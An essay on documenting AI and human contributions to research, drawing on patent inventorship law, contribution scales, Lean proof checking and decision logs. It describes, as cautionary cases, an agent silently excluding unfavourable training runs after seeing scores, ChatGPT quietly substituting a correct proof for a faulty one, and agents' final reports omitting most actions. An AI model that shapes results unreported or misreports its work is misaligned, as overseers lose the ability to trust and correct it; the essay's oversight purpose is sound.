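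In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), which the USPTO cites for its definition of conception, the court decided a dispute over the HIV drug AZT by distinguishing having an idea from showing that it works. Researchers at Burroughs Wellcome thought that AZT might treat HIV infection and sent a sample to scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, who found that it worked against the virus in human cells. Makers of generic drugs argued that this made those scientists co-inventors. The court disagreed for five of the six patents because the company's researchers had described the treatment in a draft patent application before the results arrived, and an inventor can conceive something without knowing that it will work.

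So the people who ran the decisive test were not counted as inventors. That may be a fair way to assign a patent, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the drug would have needed the test results more than the inventor's name.

Conception can't always be cleanly separated from execution. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), which concerned the gene for a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, the same court held that nobody had conceived the isolated gene until somebody had isolated it, because before then nobody could describe it precisely enough. A training method that an AAR revises over dozens of runs may be similar, in that no person or model can describe the final version until the experiments have shaped it. Recording "Idea: human; execution: model" would then be inaccurate, because the work was never divided that way.

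### Why an inventor's word is not enough

In a dispute over who had an idea, or when, an inventor can't win on their testimony alone. US courts require corroboration, meaning evidence from another source, because an inventor with a patent at stake has a reason to remember events favourably. A colleague's testimony, a dated letter or a prototype can all help. In *Price v. Symsek* (1993), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, said that judges should weigh all such evidence together, so no single document has to prove the inventor's whole account.

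This rule made laboratory notebooks legal evidence as well as scientific records. Researchers were traditionally advised to write in a bound book with numbered pages, date every entry, and have a colleague who was not a co-inventor read and sign it. It is hard to add a page to a bound book unnoticed, and the colleague can later confirm that the entry existed on the date of the signature. Notebooks mattered most while the United States gave patents to the first person to invent something. Since March 2013 the first inventor to file has generally had priority, but notebooks can still help show who the inventors were.

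A signed notebook page is limited evidence of what it records. In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), witnesses swore that they had read and understood pages of a scientist's notebook on particular dates. The court held that this established only that the pages existed by then, and didn't independently support what the scientist had written on them.

The frozen mini-papers in Chen and colleagues' study also prove when the text existed, but not where the idea came from. A saved log of the AAR's searches and drafts would be better evidence, because an overseer could see whether the paper or the idea appeared in it first.

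The corroboration rule guards against people who claim too much credit, so it fits Khanna, Putterman and Song's statement poorly, because they gave credit to a model. That makes their account easier to believe, although researchers could also have reasons to exaggerate a model's part, such as the attention it brings. The conversation logs would be the natural corroboration, and would also show what "minimal" intervention meant, such as whether the researchers only stated the problem or turned the model away from several dead ends.

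### When the inventor used AI

In February 2024, the USPTO tried to apply the courts' test for joint inventorship to people who invent with AI. The test, from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), requires each person to contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention. The contribution must also be more than trivial relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what is already well known. Under the USPTO's approach, someone who merely recognised that a model's output was valuable would not necessarily qualify as an inventor, but someone who built a prompt around a specific problem to draw out a particular solution might.

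The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. A model isn't a person and can't be a joint inventor, so the *Pannu* test applies only where two or more people worked on the invention. A person working alone with a model must meet the ordinary standard of conception. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, argue that the law has not changed. Both versions rest on the same court decisions, but the office's new leadership wants examiners to read them more flexibly and favour granting patents.

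In its new guidance, the USPTO accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas", but says that they remain tools of the human inventor who conceived the invention. It doesn't explain who conceived the invention if the AI system's idea was already definite and complete.

That is roughly the situation in the minimum spanning tree paper. Even without the other obstacles to patenting an algorithm in the abstract, GPT-6.2 Astra could not be the inventor. The three researchers verified a solution that already existed, which puts them closer to the scientists who tested AZT than to those who proposed it. They might reply that they formed a complete idea of the algorithm in their own minds as they worked through the model's output. They could also cite a ruling, quoted by the USPTO, that Samuel Morse was no less an inventor for having taken advice from experts. But Morse combined what he learned into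 a telegraph himself. By the researchers' own account, the model did most of the work of putting the algorithm together, so the algorithm may have no inventor.

In practice the question might never come up, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. It also tells examiners to reject every claim in an application that names an AI system as an inventor. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) concludes that companies should document human contributions and avoid naming AI systems in application materials. This is sensible advice for someone who wants a patent, but a research lab that followed it would record in detail what people did and very little of what the models did, and its overseers need both.

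### What an overseer can borrow

Some computer scientists already name the parts of a paper that AI affected, which is more useful than stating AI's role in the project as a whole. *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to develop the ideas and proofs in one section, and that GPT-6 Astra helped with the results and algorithms in two others. A reader who wants to recheck the AI-assisted mathematics knows where to start. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says that the researchers developed the ideas for two theorems "through discussions with" GPT-6 Astra. A reader can tell which theorems are involved, but not whether the model proposed the central step or reacted to one that a person had proposed.

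The statement in *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) is more detailed still, matching three models to particular sections and tasks. GPT-6 Astra helped refine an algorithm and did some proof checking, but the researchers don't say whether it checked the proof of the algorithm it had refined. They say they verified every algorithm and proof themselves. They also report that another group independently used different techniques to reach matching bounds over most of the range. That agreement is better evidence for the bounds than the division of labour is.

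In all three papers, the researchers say that they verified everything. Like Bronder's acceptance of responsibility for his whole paper, this doesn't help a reader choose what to recheck. ICMJE's idea of accountability would be more useful if a lab applied it to each component, by naming a person who accepted the component and can explain why. The lab would also have to consider how much that person could have examined. Three experts can work through one algorithm line by line, but no researcher could do that for the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study. A researcher's signature for all of them wouldn't show that each had been checked.

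Patent law's corroboration requirement carries over more easily, because a model's account of where its idea came from resembles an inventor's testimony. The account may be accurate, but an overseer needs to check it against something else, such as the log, an earlier draft or the paper the model cites. A researcher's memory of having had the idea first needs the same check.

None of the three schemes adequately describes the role of a person who chooses among a model's proposals. Suppose a model suggests twenty benchmarks and a researcher picks one. The researcher did not conceive the benchmark, but "execution" is the wrong word for the choice because it could determine the result. Chen and colleagues showed in their prompt-injection experiment that a method can look excellent on one benchmark and nearly useless on another. An overseer would therefore want to know what the other nineteen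 benchmarks were, who rejected them, and whether that person had already seen any scores.

Records of checks need more detail too. Khanna, Putterman and Song say that they verified the argument carefully, which is about as much as anyone expects in a short statement. A record for an overseer would list what each person checked, how they checked it, and what they left out. For a proof, it could list which lemmas someone had rederived and which they had only read. For an alignment experiment, it could show that somebody tested whether the scoring script ran correctly but nobody asked whether its definition of honesty was sensible.

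The schemes also don't show what would happen if a component were wrong. An error in a central lemma could invalidate the minimum spanning tree theorem, while an error in the paper's account of earlier algorithms would probably need only a correction. The lemma and the account could still carry the same origin label. In alignment research, a faulty scoring script could change a lab's view of whether a model is safe to release, while a mislabelled chart might have no effect. To direct their effort well, overseers would need a record of which conclusions depend on each component.

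## Choosing labels for ideas, execution and checks

Suppose a lab claims that a new training method makes its chatbot less deceptive. A researcher wrote the definition of deception. An AI agent came up with the training method and wrote the code. The agent also proposed the benchmark, which the researcher accepted. It wrote a script to score the chatbot's answers, and another instance of the same model checked the script. The agent then trained the chatbot 12 times and left out four runs that it counted as failed, under a rule that nobody discussed. In the other eight runs, the share of test conversations in which the chatbot deceived the user fell from 30% to 18% on average.

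The lab could truthfully describe this project as "AI-assisted, with human review", but an overseer would learn almost nothing from that about where to look. To write a more useful record, the lab has to decide how finely to divide the project, what to write about each part and how to describe checks.

### Five scales for one result

*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes labels for AI-assisted work in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. The labels cover four stages: formulating the question, finding a solution, verifying it and explaining it to people. Verification has two scales because checking an argument differs from checking a calculation. The definitions below are shortened from the paper.

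| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| **Formulation** | |
| F-0 | A person gave the AI a question so specific that it only had to look for the answer |
| F-1 | A person supplied a broad aim or first question, and the AI proposed a change that redirected the research |
| F-2 | With only general guidance about the field, the AI found a question and explained why it was new and important before anyone selected it |
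| **Solution** | |
| S-0 | A researcher gave the AI the problem and received a candidate idea or proof, with at most a brief follow-up |
| S-1 | People and the AI repeatedly exchanged ideas, objections and drafts |
| S-2 | The AI worked in an automated loop, for example with programs that scored its attempts or with other agents |
| **Analytical verification** | |
| A-0 | Neither human experts nor a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs step by step) has checked all the essential reasoning |
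| A-1 | The authors or their collaborators checked or reconstructed the whole argument |
| A-2 | A qualified expert who had no part in producing the argument checked it |
| A-3 | A proof assistant accepted a formal version of the argument |
| **Numerical certification** | |
| N-0 | The result doesn't depend on numerical work |
| N-1 | Simulations, plots or ordinary calculations support the claim without proving it |
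| N-2 | An exact or rigorously bounded computation establishes a precise, finite claim |
| N-3 | Someone independently reproduced that computation, or a formal proof covers its checker and its link to the theorem |
| **Articulation** | |
| T-0 | The AI wrote the final text, and people gave directions, feedback or a brief review |
| T-1 | Much of the text came from the AI, and the authors edited and reorganised it |
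| T-2 | People wrote the text or substantially reorganised it around the main ideas |

A finished paper doesn't contain the evidence needed to distinguish between some labels. To tell F-1 from F-2, a reader has to know how the conversation began and how people settled on the final question. An AI that rewords a researcher's question or later supplies a motivation for it did not originate the question.

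The solution scale describes a way of working but gives little information about who did the hard part. A single prompt may follow months of human work to find the right question. In an automated loop, people may put most of their effort into designing the program that scores the attempts. The AARs in Chen and colleagues' study would be at S-2, but that label wouldn't show that people chose the benchmarks for them.

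On the analytical scale, a result reaches A-1 only if its authors say that they checked the complete argument. Accepting responsibility for the paper is not enough. Khanna, Putterman and Song did say so, which would put their network algorithm at A-1. The levels are also not quite cumulative, since a result can reach A-3 without any person having understood it. Tian and Narayanan point out that a formal proof doesn't explain the ideas behind a result or support extra claims in the accompanying text.

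The two verification scales need some adapting for alignment experiments, which rarely contain proofs. In the deception project, the calculation is scoring the answers and averaging the runs, and the reasoning is the argument that a lower score on this benchmark means the chatbot deceives people less. If an outside team reran everything and got 30% and 18% again, the calculation would rate something like N-3, even if nobody had examined the argument.

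### Rules for assigning the levels

Checking a component doesn't change where it came from. If an AI supplies a lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one) and the authors verify it, the lemma is still an AI contribution, and the proof can reach A-1. If nobody has checked the lemma, the proof does not reach A-1, even if people wrote the rest of it themselves.

Labs could easily lose the record of where an idea came from when a person approves it. Once the researcher in the deception project had accepted the benchmark, it would be natural to record it as a human decision. Suppose the lab learned a year later that the model that proposed it tended to propose benchmarks on which its own methods did well. The lab would want to find every benchmark the model had proposed, and it could do so only if nobody had overwritten the origin labels on approval.

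The overall assessment of a result depends on its weakest essential part. Tian and Narayanan apply this to work by Dimitris Papailiopoulos on a channel that drops some of the bits sent through it without showing where. With the help of AI agents, he estimated the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which information can reliably get through, to within one hundredth of a bit. He published rigorous computations, which qualify for N-2. But the agents had audited one another, and he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore rate the reasoning A-0 and call the whole result provisional, because the computations can't establish the argument that connects them to the channel.

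If a conclusion needs several steps to be right, the chance that all of them are right can't exceed the chance that the least certain one is, and it is usually lower. Five independent steps that are each 95% likely to be right have only a 77% chance of all being right. This limit applies only to indispensable steps. If the lab had tested its method on two benchmarks, and either result would have been enough to support the claim, a flaw in one would still leave the claim supported by the other.

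The last rule is to mark guesses as guesses. Tian and Narayanan put an asterisk on any level they inferred from context and a dash where they had too little information to assign one. They classified 24 results this way, including one of Tian's own, and used AI to help propose and refine the classifications. They could not assign a solution level to 11 of the results, and for nine they could not say what analytical verification had taken place. Only one result may have reached A-2, and they were unsure whether the experts involved were independent. The people who produced these results had mostly disclosed their use of AI, so the gaps suggest that someone who wants to check the work can learn little from an ordinary disclosure.

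All 24 results are at F-0. AI may not yet originate research questions in this field or, as Tian and Narayanan note, authors may be unwilling to report it when it does. Their sample was illustrative and chosen partly from published disclosures, so it can't show which explanation is right. A lab's own record has a similar weakness if readers take a blank origin field to mean "human", so "unknown" should be a separate label.

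### Papers, components and autonomy levels

A single label for a whole paper can be badly wrong. Tian and Narayanan describe a paper by Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami on a conjecture about how much a one-bit summary of a message can reveal about a noisy copy of it. AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under Mahdavifar and Beirami's general direction, and a proof assistant has since checked it. The two researchers took a much larger part in extending the work to longer summaries, where they chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence. Some of that evidence came from numerical searches that support a conjecture without proving it. The label "AI-generated and formally verified" would fit the proof of the main theorem but misdescribe the extension.

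Labelling each component avoids this but requires many more entries. Six labels for each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would make 9,606. Labelling by component is also sometimes impossible, because after weeks of conversation between a researcher and a model, nobody may be able to say who supplied a particular step. Tian and Narayanan accept that an account of the whole paper may then be more appropriate, and they don't expect authors to attribute every step of a proof. They also don't judge a component by its length, since a short lemma may have removed the main obstacle to a theorem.

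A different approach is to rate how independently the AI worked. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) defines five levels for a research workflow:

- **L0:** people do all the research and make all the judgments.
- **L1:** people lead, and AI helps with limited tasks such as searching the literature or drafting.
- **L2:** AI carries out substantial parts of the work, but people verify the results and decide what to accept.
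- **L3:** AI coordinates most of the work, and people step in for exceptions instead of verifying each stage.
- **L4:** AI can complete research without people being needed for routine progress, though institutions may still audit it.

A system that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript is still at L2 if people have to establish whether the results are valid, because the boundary between L2 and L3 doesn't depend on how many steps the AI can complete. This makes the scale useful for deciding how much supervision a system needs, but less useful for finding faults. The deception project would be at L2 because the researcher still has to decide whether to accept the result, and it would stay there even if the researcher had chosen the benchmark and written the scoring code. The ZGCM-1 team's task-by-task ratings have the same weakness within each task.

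Other lists sort entries by the kind of contribution. The mathematician Terence Tao's public list of AI work on Erdős problems, the many open questions that Paul Erdős left behind, separates proofs that AI produced from literature searches and from formal versions of existing proofs. A careless headline writer might describe all three as "AI solved an Erdős problem", but a reader would check them differently. For a literature search, the reader would check whether the old paper answers the question.

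Labels are most useful to an overseer when they give both the stage and the component. The overseer can use the component to identify what could be wrong, and the stage to see whether the model supplied the idea, carried it out or checked it. An autonomy level can go at the top of the record as background.

### The dispute over percentages

Many people would prefer a single percentage for AI's contribution. It is short, needs no explanation and makes projects easy to compare. The head of a lab could plot it over time to see how much research the lab had handed over to AI. Even a rough figure would distinguish a project in which a model corrected some grammar from one in which it did nearly everything.

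According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, users of IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit first report how much work the human did relative to the AI, then what the AI contributed and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit turns their answers into a standard statement. The Agents4Science conference also asked authors for the rough shares of human and AI work at each stage.

IBM's researchers based the toolkit partly on a survey of 155 of the company's workers. Respondents cared about the kind, quality and originality of AI's contribution as well as the amount. They generally gave a person more credit than an AI for equivalent work. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because people think mental work takes a human more effort. Someone who gave credit this way when estimating a percentage would tend to understate the model's share. The toolkit also relies on people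 reporting AI use honestly, and IBM developers had been reluctant to tag code written with an AI assistant, in some cases because they would be embarrassed if colleagues knew.

A more basic problem is the lack of a common unit for measuring contributions. Tian and Narayanan note that time spent, length of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can all give different answers. In the deception project, a person supplied one of the six components, or about 17%, and none of the code. If that person spent two eight-hour days on the definition and the agent produced its ideas and code in an hour, the human share of the working time would be over 90%. An overseer who read any of these figures without its unit would get a false impression of the project.

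Contributions also depend on one another. Without the definition, the lab would have nothing to measure, and without the training method it would have nothing to test. The result needs both, so either could be credited with 100% of it. The Shapley value, game theory's standard way to divide a joint gain, averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. It gives two indispensable contributions half each, even if one took a minute and the other a year. This split doesn't show which contribution is more likely to contain a mistake, though it may be a fair way to share a prize.

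*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) also rejects calculating an overall "AI share", arguing that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and an author's final approval can't be put on one scale. Its dialog reports instead count the times the person or the AI changed the course of the work.

Percentages are fine when they count something definite. For example, somebody can check the claim "A model wrote 95% of the lines in this repository." A lab could also track the share of components checked only by the model that made them. That would show more about the lab's exposure to error than any estimate of AI's share of the credit.

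### What a passed check covers

Labels for checks need at least as much care as labels for origin. Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the claim (what the researchers state in their paper), the artefact (what somebody runs or tests) and the verdict (the result). In the deception project, the claim is that the training method reduces deception. The artefact is the scoring script, applied to answers to the benchmark's questions. The verdict is that the score fell from 30% to 18%.

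A reliable tool gives a correct verdict on the artefact. If the script has no bugs, the score really did fall. But the tool can't establish fidelity, which is whether the artefact matches the claim. The script might count only false statements, in which case a chatbot that learned to mislead people with carefully chosen truths would get a better score.

Mathematics has the clearest examples because its checks are otherwise so strong. Lean is a proof assistant, and any proof it accepts follows from the axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though the code compiles. Lean would accept no proof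 of it, but would not detect that it was the wrong theorem.

A check can also concern the right theorem and the wrong argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to write the given argument in Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct version, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, and the proof that the user wanted checked is still wrong.

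Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the same claim, with the same conditions and quantities, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem, but someone who wants to reuse the steps of the proof needs both. OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time shows the difference. One estimate in the written paper bounds the output of a calculation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The Lean version that Bastounis and colleagues compared with it uses five more, which makes the estimate weaker. They say Lean establishes that the theorem is correct. But a mathematician who borrowed the four-derivative estimate from the paper would be relying on something that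 this Lean code doesn't prove.

Such mismatches arise because an AI that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can succeed either by translating the argument or by replacing it with a different one. Similarly, an agent that revises a scoring script until it runs without errors and gives plausible numbers can end up with a script that doesn't measure what was intended.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that most translations are hard to check. But sometimes a person has to say what they meant. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a claim that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. Their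 software tested both readings and left the choice to the author.

### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Reviewers could not read all the manuscripts quickly, so the formal proofs mattered a great deal. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

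"Some Lean code" can describe very different situations. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI published the code alongside the paper without claiming that it covered the main theorem. But a record labelled "checked in Lean" would lead most people to think that Lean had verified that theorem.

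For the remaining results, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the written one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. More than a month after the release, Xena reported that nobody had done so systematically, though it saw no reason to expect failures. An expert can often make the comparison quickly, but not always. For one recent formal proof, of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite groups, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena considers the proof's success the strongest evidence that these lines are right, because a garbled version of the theorem would probably have been false, and no proof of it could have passed.

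Alignment researchers don't have this safeguard. A wrong definition of deception still produces a score, and the score can still improve.

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. All three had the same origin label as the other 719, so the label did not help anyone find the error. Once somebody had found it, the useful information was which other papers relied on the same step. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics.

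Tian and Narayanan classified 24 results, including two manuscripts from the release. They rated one A-3 but gave the other, on a related conjecture, no analytical level because they found no record of a complete human check or a formal proof. They could distinguish the two because OpenAI had published a short note on which results its Lean code covered. Such a note takes little effort to write, and a lab could attach one to any check.

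OpenAI gave less information about how its model found the proofs. Leech and colleagues say that only ten proofs came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts. For an earlier set of proofs, Willison (2026) describes a document in which a model used reasoning logs that OpenAI did not publish to reconstruct how each proof was developed. Readers can't compare the reconstruction with the logs, so it has the same weakness as an inventor's uncorroborated testimony.

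### When a second checker adds little

A lab can reduce the chance of missing an error by having two checkers look at the same component, provided that they don't tend to miss the same things. Suppose each misses a given error with probability *m*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss together. The chance that both miss it is

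*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

In the earlier invented example, 10% of components contain an error and one reviewer misses 20% of errors, so about 2.2% of the components that pass are wrong. With a second reviewer, the record would always contain two approvals, but the error rate would depend on how correlated the two reviewers' misses are. It would fall to 0.4% if the misses were independent and to 1.3% with a correlation of 0.5, and it would stay at 2.2% with a correlation of 1.

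Copies of one model probably fall towards the higher end, since they share their training. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for alignment work, and it surely varies with the task. Two copies that recalculate an average from the raw data may make few mistakes in common, because the task has one clear answer, but if they read an ambiguous definition of deception, they may well settle on the same interpretation.

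Eigner and colleagues go further and say that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of fidelity, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. This seems a little too strong, because agreement rules out some errors if the systems sometimes misread claims differently. But it is weak evidence, and using a different model may not make it much stronger. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that even programs people develop independently fail in correlated ways.

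An objection from another copy of the same model is more useful than its approval, as when the second instance of Claude Fable 5 rejected the central claim of *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*. An objection gives people something specific to examine, whereas they can't tell whether approval means the work is sound or both copies have the same blind spot.

OpenAI used one model to help check another when it attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that the company arranged exchanges between its research model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and that people selected the best of a few attempts for some problems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback later indicated that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct, but that one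 OpenAI had been confident in was wrong. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT had approved the incorrect proof, so the case can't show how useful its checking was. A record of what ChatGPT examined and what it concluded about each proof would have shown this.

Eigner and colleagues suggest several ways to make a check more informative. The researchers fix the wording of each claim before any tool runs, so that nobody can swap in an easier claim later. Each tool works from that wording and never from another tool's code, so that one misreading doesn't spread to all of them. An auditor who hasn't seen the builder's reasoning translates the code back into a plain sentence and compares it with the claim. The auditor also changes one thing that should affect the result and checks whether it does. For the deception project, someone could replace 20 honest answers with blatant lies and rerun the scoring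 script. If the score barely moved, the script would not be measuring deception.

These are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work. Eigner and colleagues tried part of their method on two short mathematical claims and did not run the audit. One AI wrote up the claims for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times. Eigner and colleagues recommend repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer.

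### Labelling the deception project

The six components of the invented project could have these entries:

| Component | Origin | Checks so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of deception | Human | None | Whether it covers answers that are true but misleading |
| Method idea | Model | The training runs tested it | How much of it comes from published work |
| Training code | Model | It ran without errors | Whether it carries out the method as described |
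| Benchmark choice | Model, accepted by a person | A person read the proposal | What the alternatives were, and whether anyone had already seen scores |
| Scoring code | Model | The same model reviewed it | Whether it applies the researcher's definition |
| Rule for excluding failed runs | Model, never discussed | None | What happened in the four excluded runs |

Readers can't infer the checks column from the origin column. The definition is the only component that came from a person, and nobody has checked it. A reader who took "human" to mean "safe" would overlook the definition, even though it determines what every score means. The training code has run 12 times, so it works as a program, but it may not be the right program.

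For the benchmark, "accepted" could mean that the researcher spent a morning reading the questions or that they approved a message between meetings, so the entry should record which. For the scoring code, the reviewing instance may have compared the script with the definition or only looked for bugs. If it only looked for bugs, its approval covers the link between artefact and verdict but not fidelity, which remains unchecked.

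The exclusion rule is the easiest component to overlook. In CRediT it would be included under Formal analysis or Data curation, although deciding what counts as a failure is a small part of conception. The rule could also change the result substantially. The reported fall in deception of 12 percentage points is an average over eight runs. If deception didn't change in the four excluded runs, the average fall over all 12 would be 8 points. If it rose by 12 points in each of them, the average fall would be only 4.

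The agent may have had a good reason to leave those runs out, such as a training crash that left no chatbot to test. But it may also have excluded runs because the scoring script couldn't read the chatbot's answers, and a chatbot that has learned to be evasive might give many unreadable answers. The rule for excluding runs might be a single line of code. An overseer can't tell from the final figures why runs were excluded, and the researcher can't explain a decision they never knew about.

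## Writing the record while the work is under way

If a lab writes its contribution record after the project, from memory and the final report, it will miss decisions like the deception project's exclusion rule, because no person remembers making them.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (*Atlas*, 2026) use a similar case to explain why they built a tool for making sense of long agent runs. A researcher comes back in the morning to an agent that has run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. The agent has also cut six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that throws away partially correct answers. The case is invented, but all 12 researchers and engineers they interviewed had trouble working out what their own agents had decided and why.

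### From the question to the final entries

Before the agent starts, a person writes down the question and the conditions for accepting an answer, and freezes that text. The deception project's condition might be that the method lowers the share of deceptive conversations by at least five percentage points, averaged over every run that finishes training. An agent that drops a finished run would then break the condition. People can't foresee every detail, so default rules help. The statistics tool that Eigner and colleagues built has 14 default rules for details that a plan leaves open, and the agent must write all its analysis code before seeing any results. A lab's own default could be that every run counts unless a person approves leaving it out. If the researchers later change the question, they save the new wording as a new version and keep the old one.

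Next, the agent saves each proposal before any results exist, as the AARs did with their mini-papers. It should also save the proposals that nobody takes up. The team can also store a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one character does. A fingerprint shows that a text is unchanged but not when it was written, so the team should send a copy to a server whose dates it can't alter.

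Whenever a person or the agent chooses between options, one of them logs the choice. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, recommends a plain text file called DECISIONS.md, with the context, decision, alternatives and consequences for each choice. Her sample entry, about how to store large matrices, records that memory had run short, why each of three other formats was rejected, and which other code the choice will affect. A contribution record also needs to include who proposed each option and whether the person or agent choosing had already seen any scores. In the deception project, a two-minute entry like this would have answered both open questions about the benchmark.

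The team also has to connect each change in the code to its source. Most teams keep code in Git, a program that stores every saved change, or commit, with its author, time and a short message. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe how they tracked the source of code changes in their fusion energy simulation software at Idaho National Laboratory. Their rules require each commit to state how much AI contributed and to link to an explanation of the change, and they keep the agents' session logs alongside the code. Because the agents neglected written instructions in long sessions, Bhave and colleagues recommend hooks, small programs that run automatically at every commit and can add the session log without relying on the agent to do it. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents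 Into Scientific Research*, suggests a "supervision log" that lists every file change with its time, including changes people make by hand.

The entry for a check names the checker and gives the exact version they looked at, the question they asked, the answer, and anything they left out. The version matters because code often changes after a check. In an example from Barnes, a script in the second step of an analysis produces data for the eighth. An agent later edits the script without telling anyone, and the eighth step's result is out of date. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that detects such changes by fingerprinting files. If a figure changes after a notebook entry cites it, the software marks the citation as stale. A lab could treat approvals the same way, marking the review of the scoring script as out of date whenever the script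 is edited.

At the end, a person compares the frozen question, the log of what ran and the final report, and writes an entry for every difference. Counting the runs is a good way to start. The deception project did 12 runs and reported eight. If an earlier entry is wrong, the person adds a correction and leaves the original readable, so later readers can see that the lab changed its mind.

### An entry for the exclusion rule

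Suppose a researcher notices the four missing runs on 20 May and goes looking for them. The script that averages the scores has a line that drops any run with more than 5% unreadable answers. Git shows that the agent added this line at 16:10 on 14 May, in a commit labelled "clean up results". According to the session log, the agent had opened the results of all 12 runs at 16:02 and then written that four had "too many unparseable answers". Nobody mentions excluding runs anywhere in the earlier conversation, and the final report says only that the score is an average over "valid runs". The researcher can now write this entry:

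| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Rule for excluding runs |
| What it does | Drops any run in which the scoring script can't read more than 5% of the answers; it dropped runs 3, 6, 7 and 11 |
| Origin | Model |
| Evidence of origin | Commit at 16:10 on 14 May; session log from 16:02 to 16:10; no earlier mention in the saved conversations |
| Results seen first? | Yes, the agent had opened the scores of all 12 runs |
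| Reason the agent gave | "Too many unparseable answers" |
| Alternatives | None in the log. Added on 20 May: keep every run; have a person score the unreadable answers; repeat the four runs |
| Accepted by | Nobody at the time; the researcher learned of the rule on 20 May |
| What depends on it | The reported fall in deception from 30% to 18% |
| Checks | The researcher confirmed that the rule drops these four runs and no others |
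| Still unknown | Whether the unreadable answers were deceptive, and how the result changes if they count |

The agent could already see the scores when it wrote the rule, so it may have chosen the rule to improve the result. Writing the rule before seeing the scores would have ruled that out. The reason it gave is evidence only of what it wrote at the time. If the researcher now decides that the rule is sensible, they add the approval as a new line with its own date and leave the origin as "model".

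The researcher can't settle the last field by averaging the readable answers from all 12 runs. If the chatbot had learned to be evasive, the average would include every run but still leave out the evasive answers within each one. Somebody has to read the omitted answers to settle the field.

This reconstruction worked because the rule was a line of code. If an agent considers a second benchmark but never runs it, the only trace may be a sentence in its reasoning, which the lab may not save.

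### What an agent's own report leaves out

An agent's final report can omit most of what it did, though having it list its decisions only when it finishes would be much less work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with the software's log of their actions, such as reading a file or running a command, in 5,851 sessions with developers. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A model that saw only the final message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the types of action.

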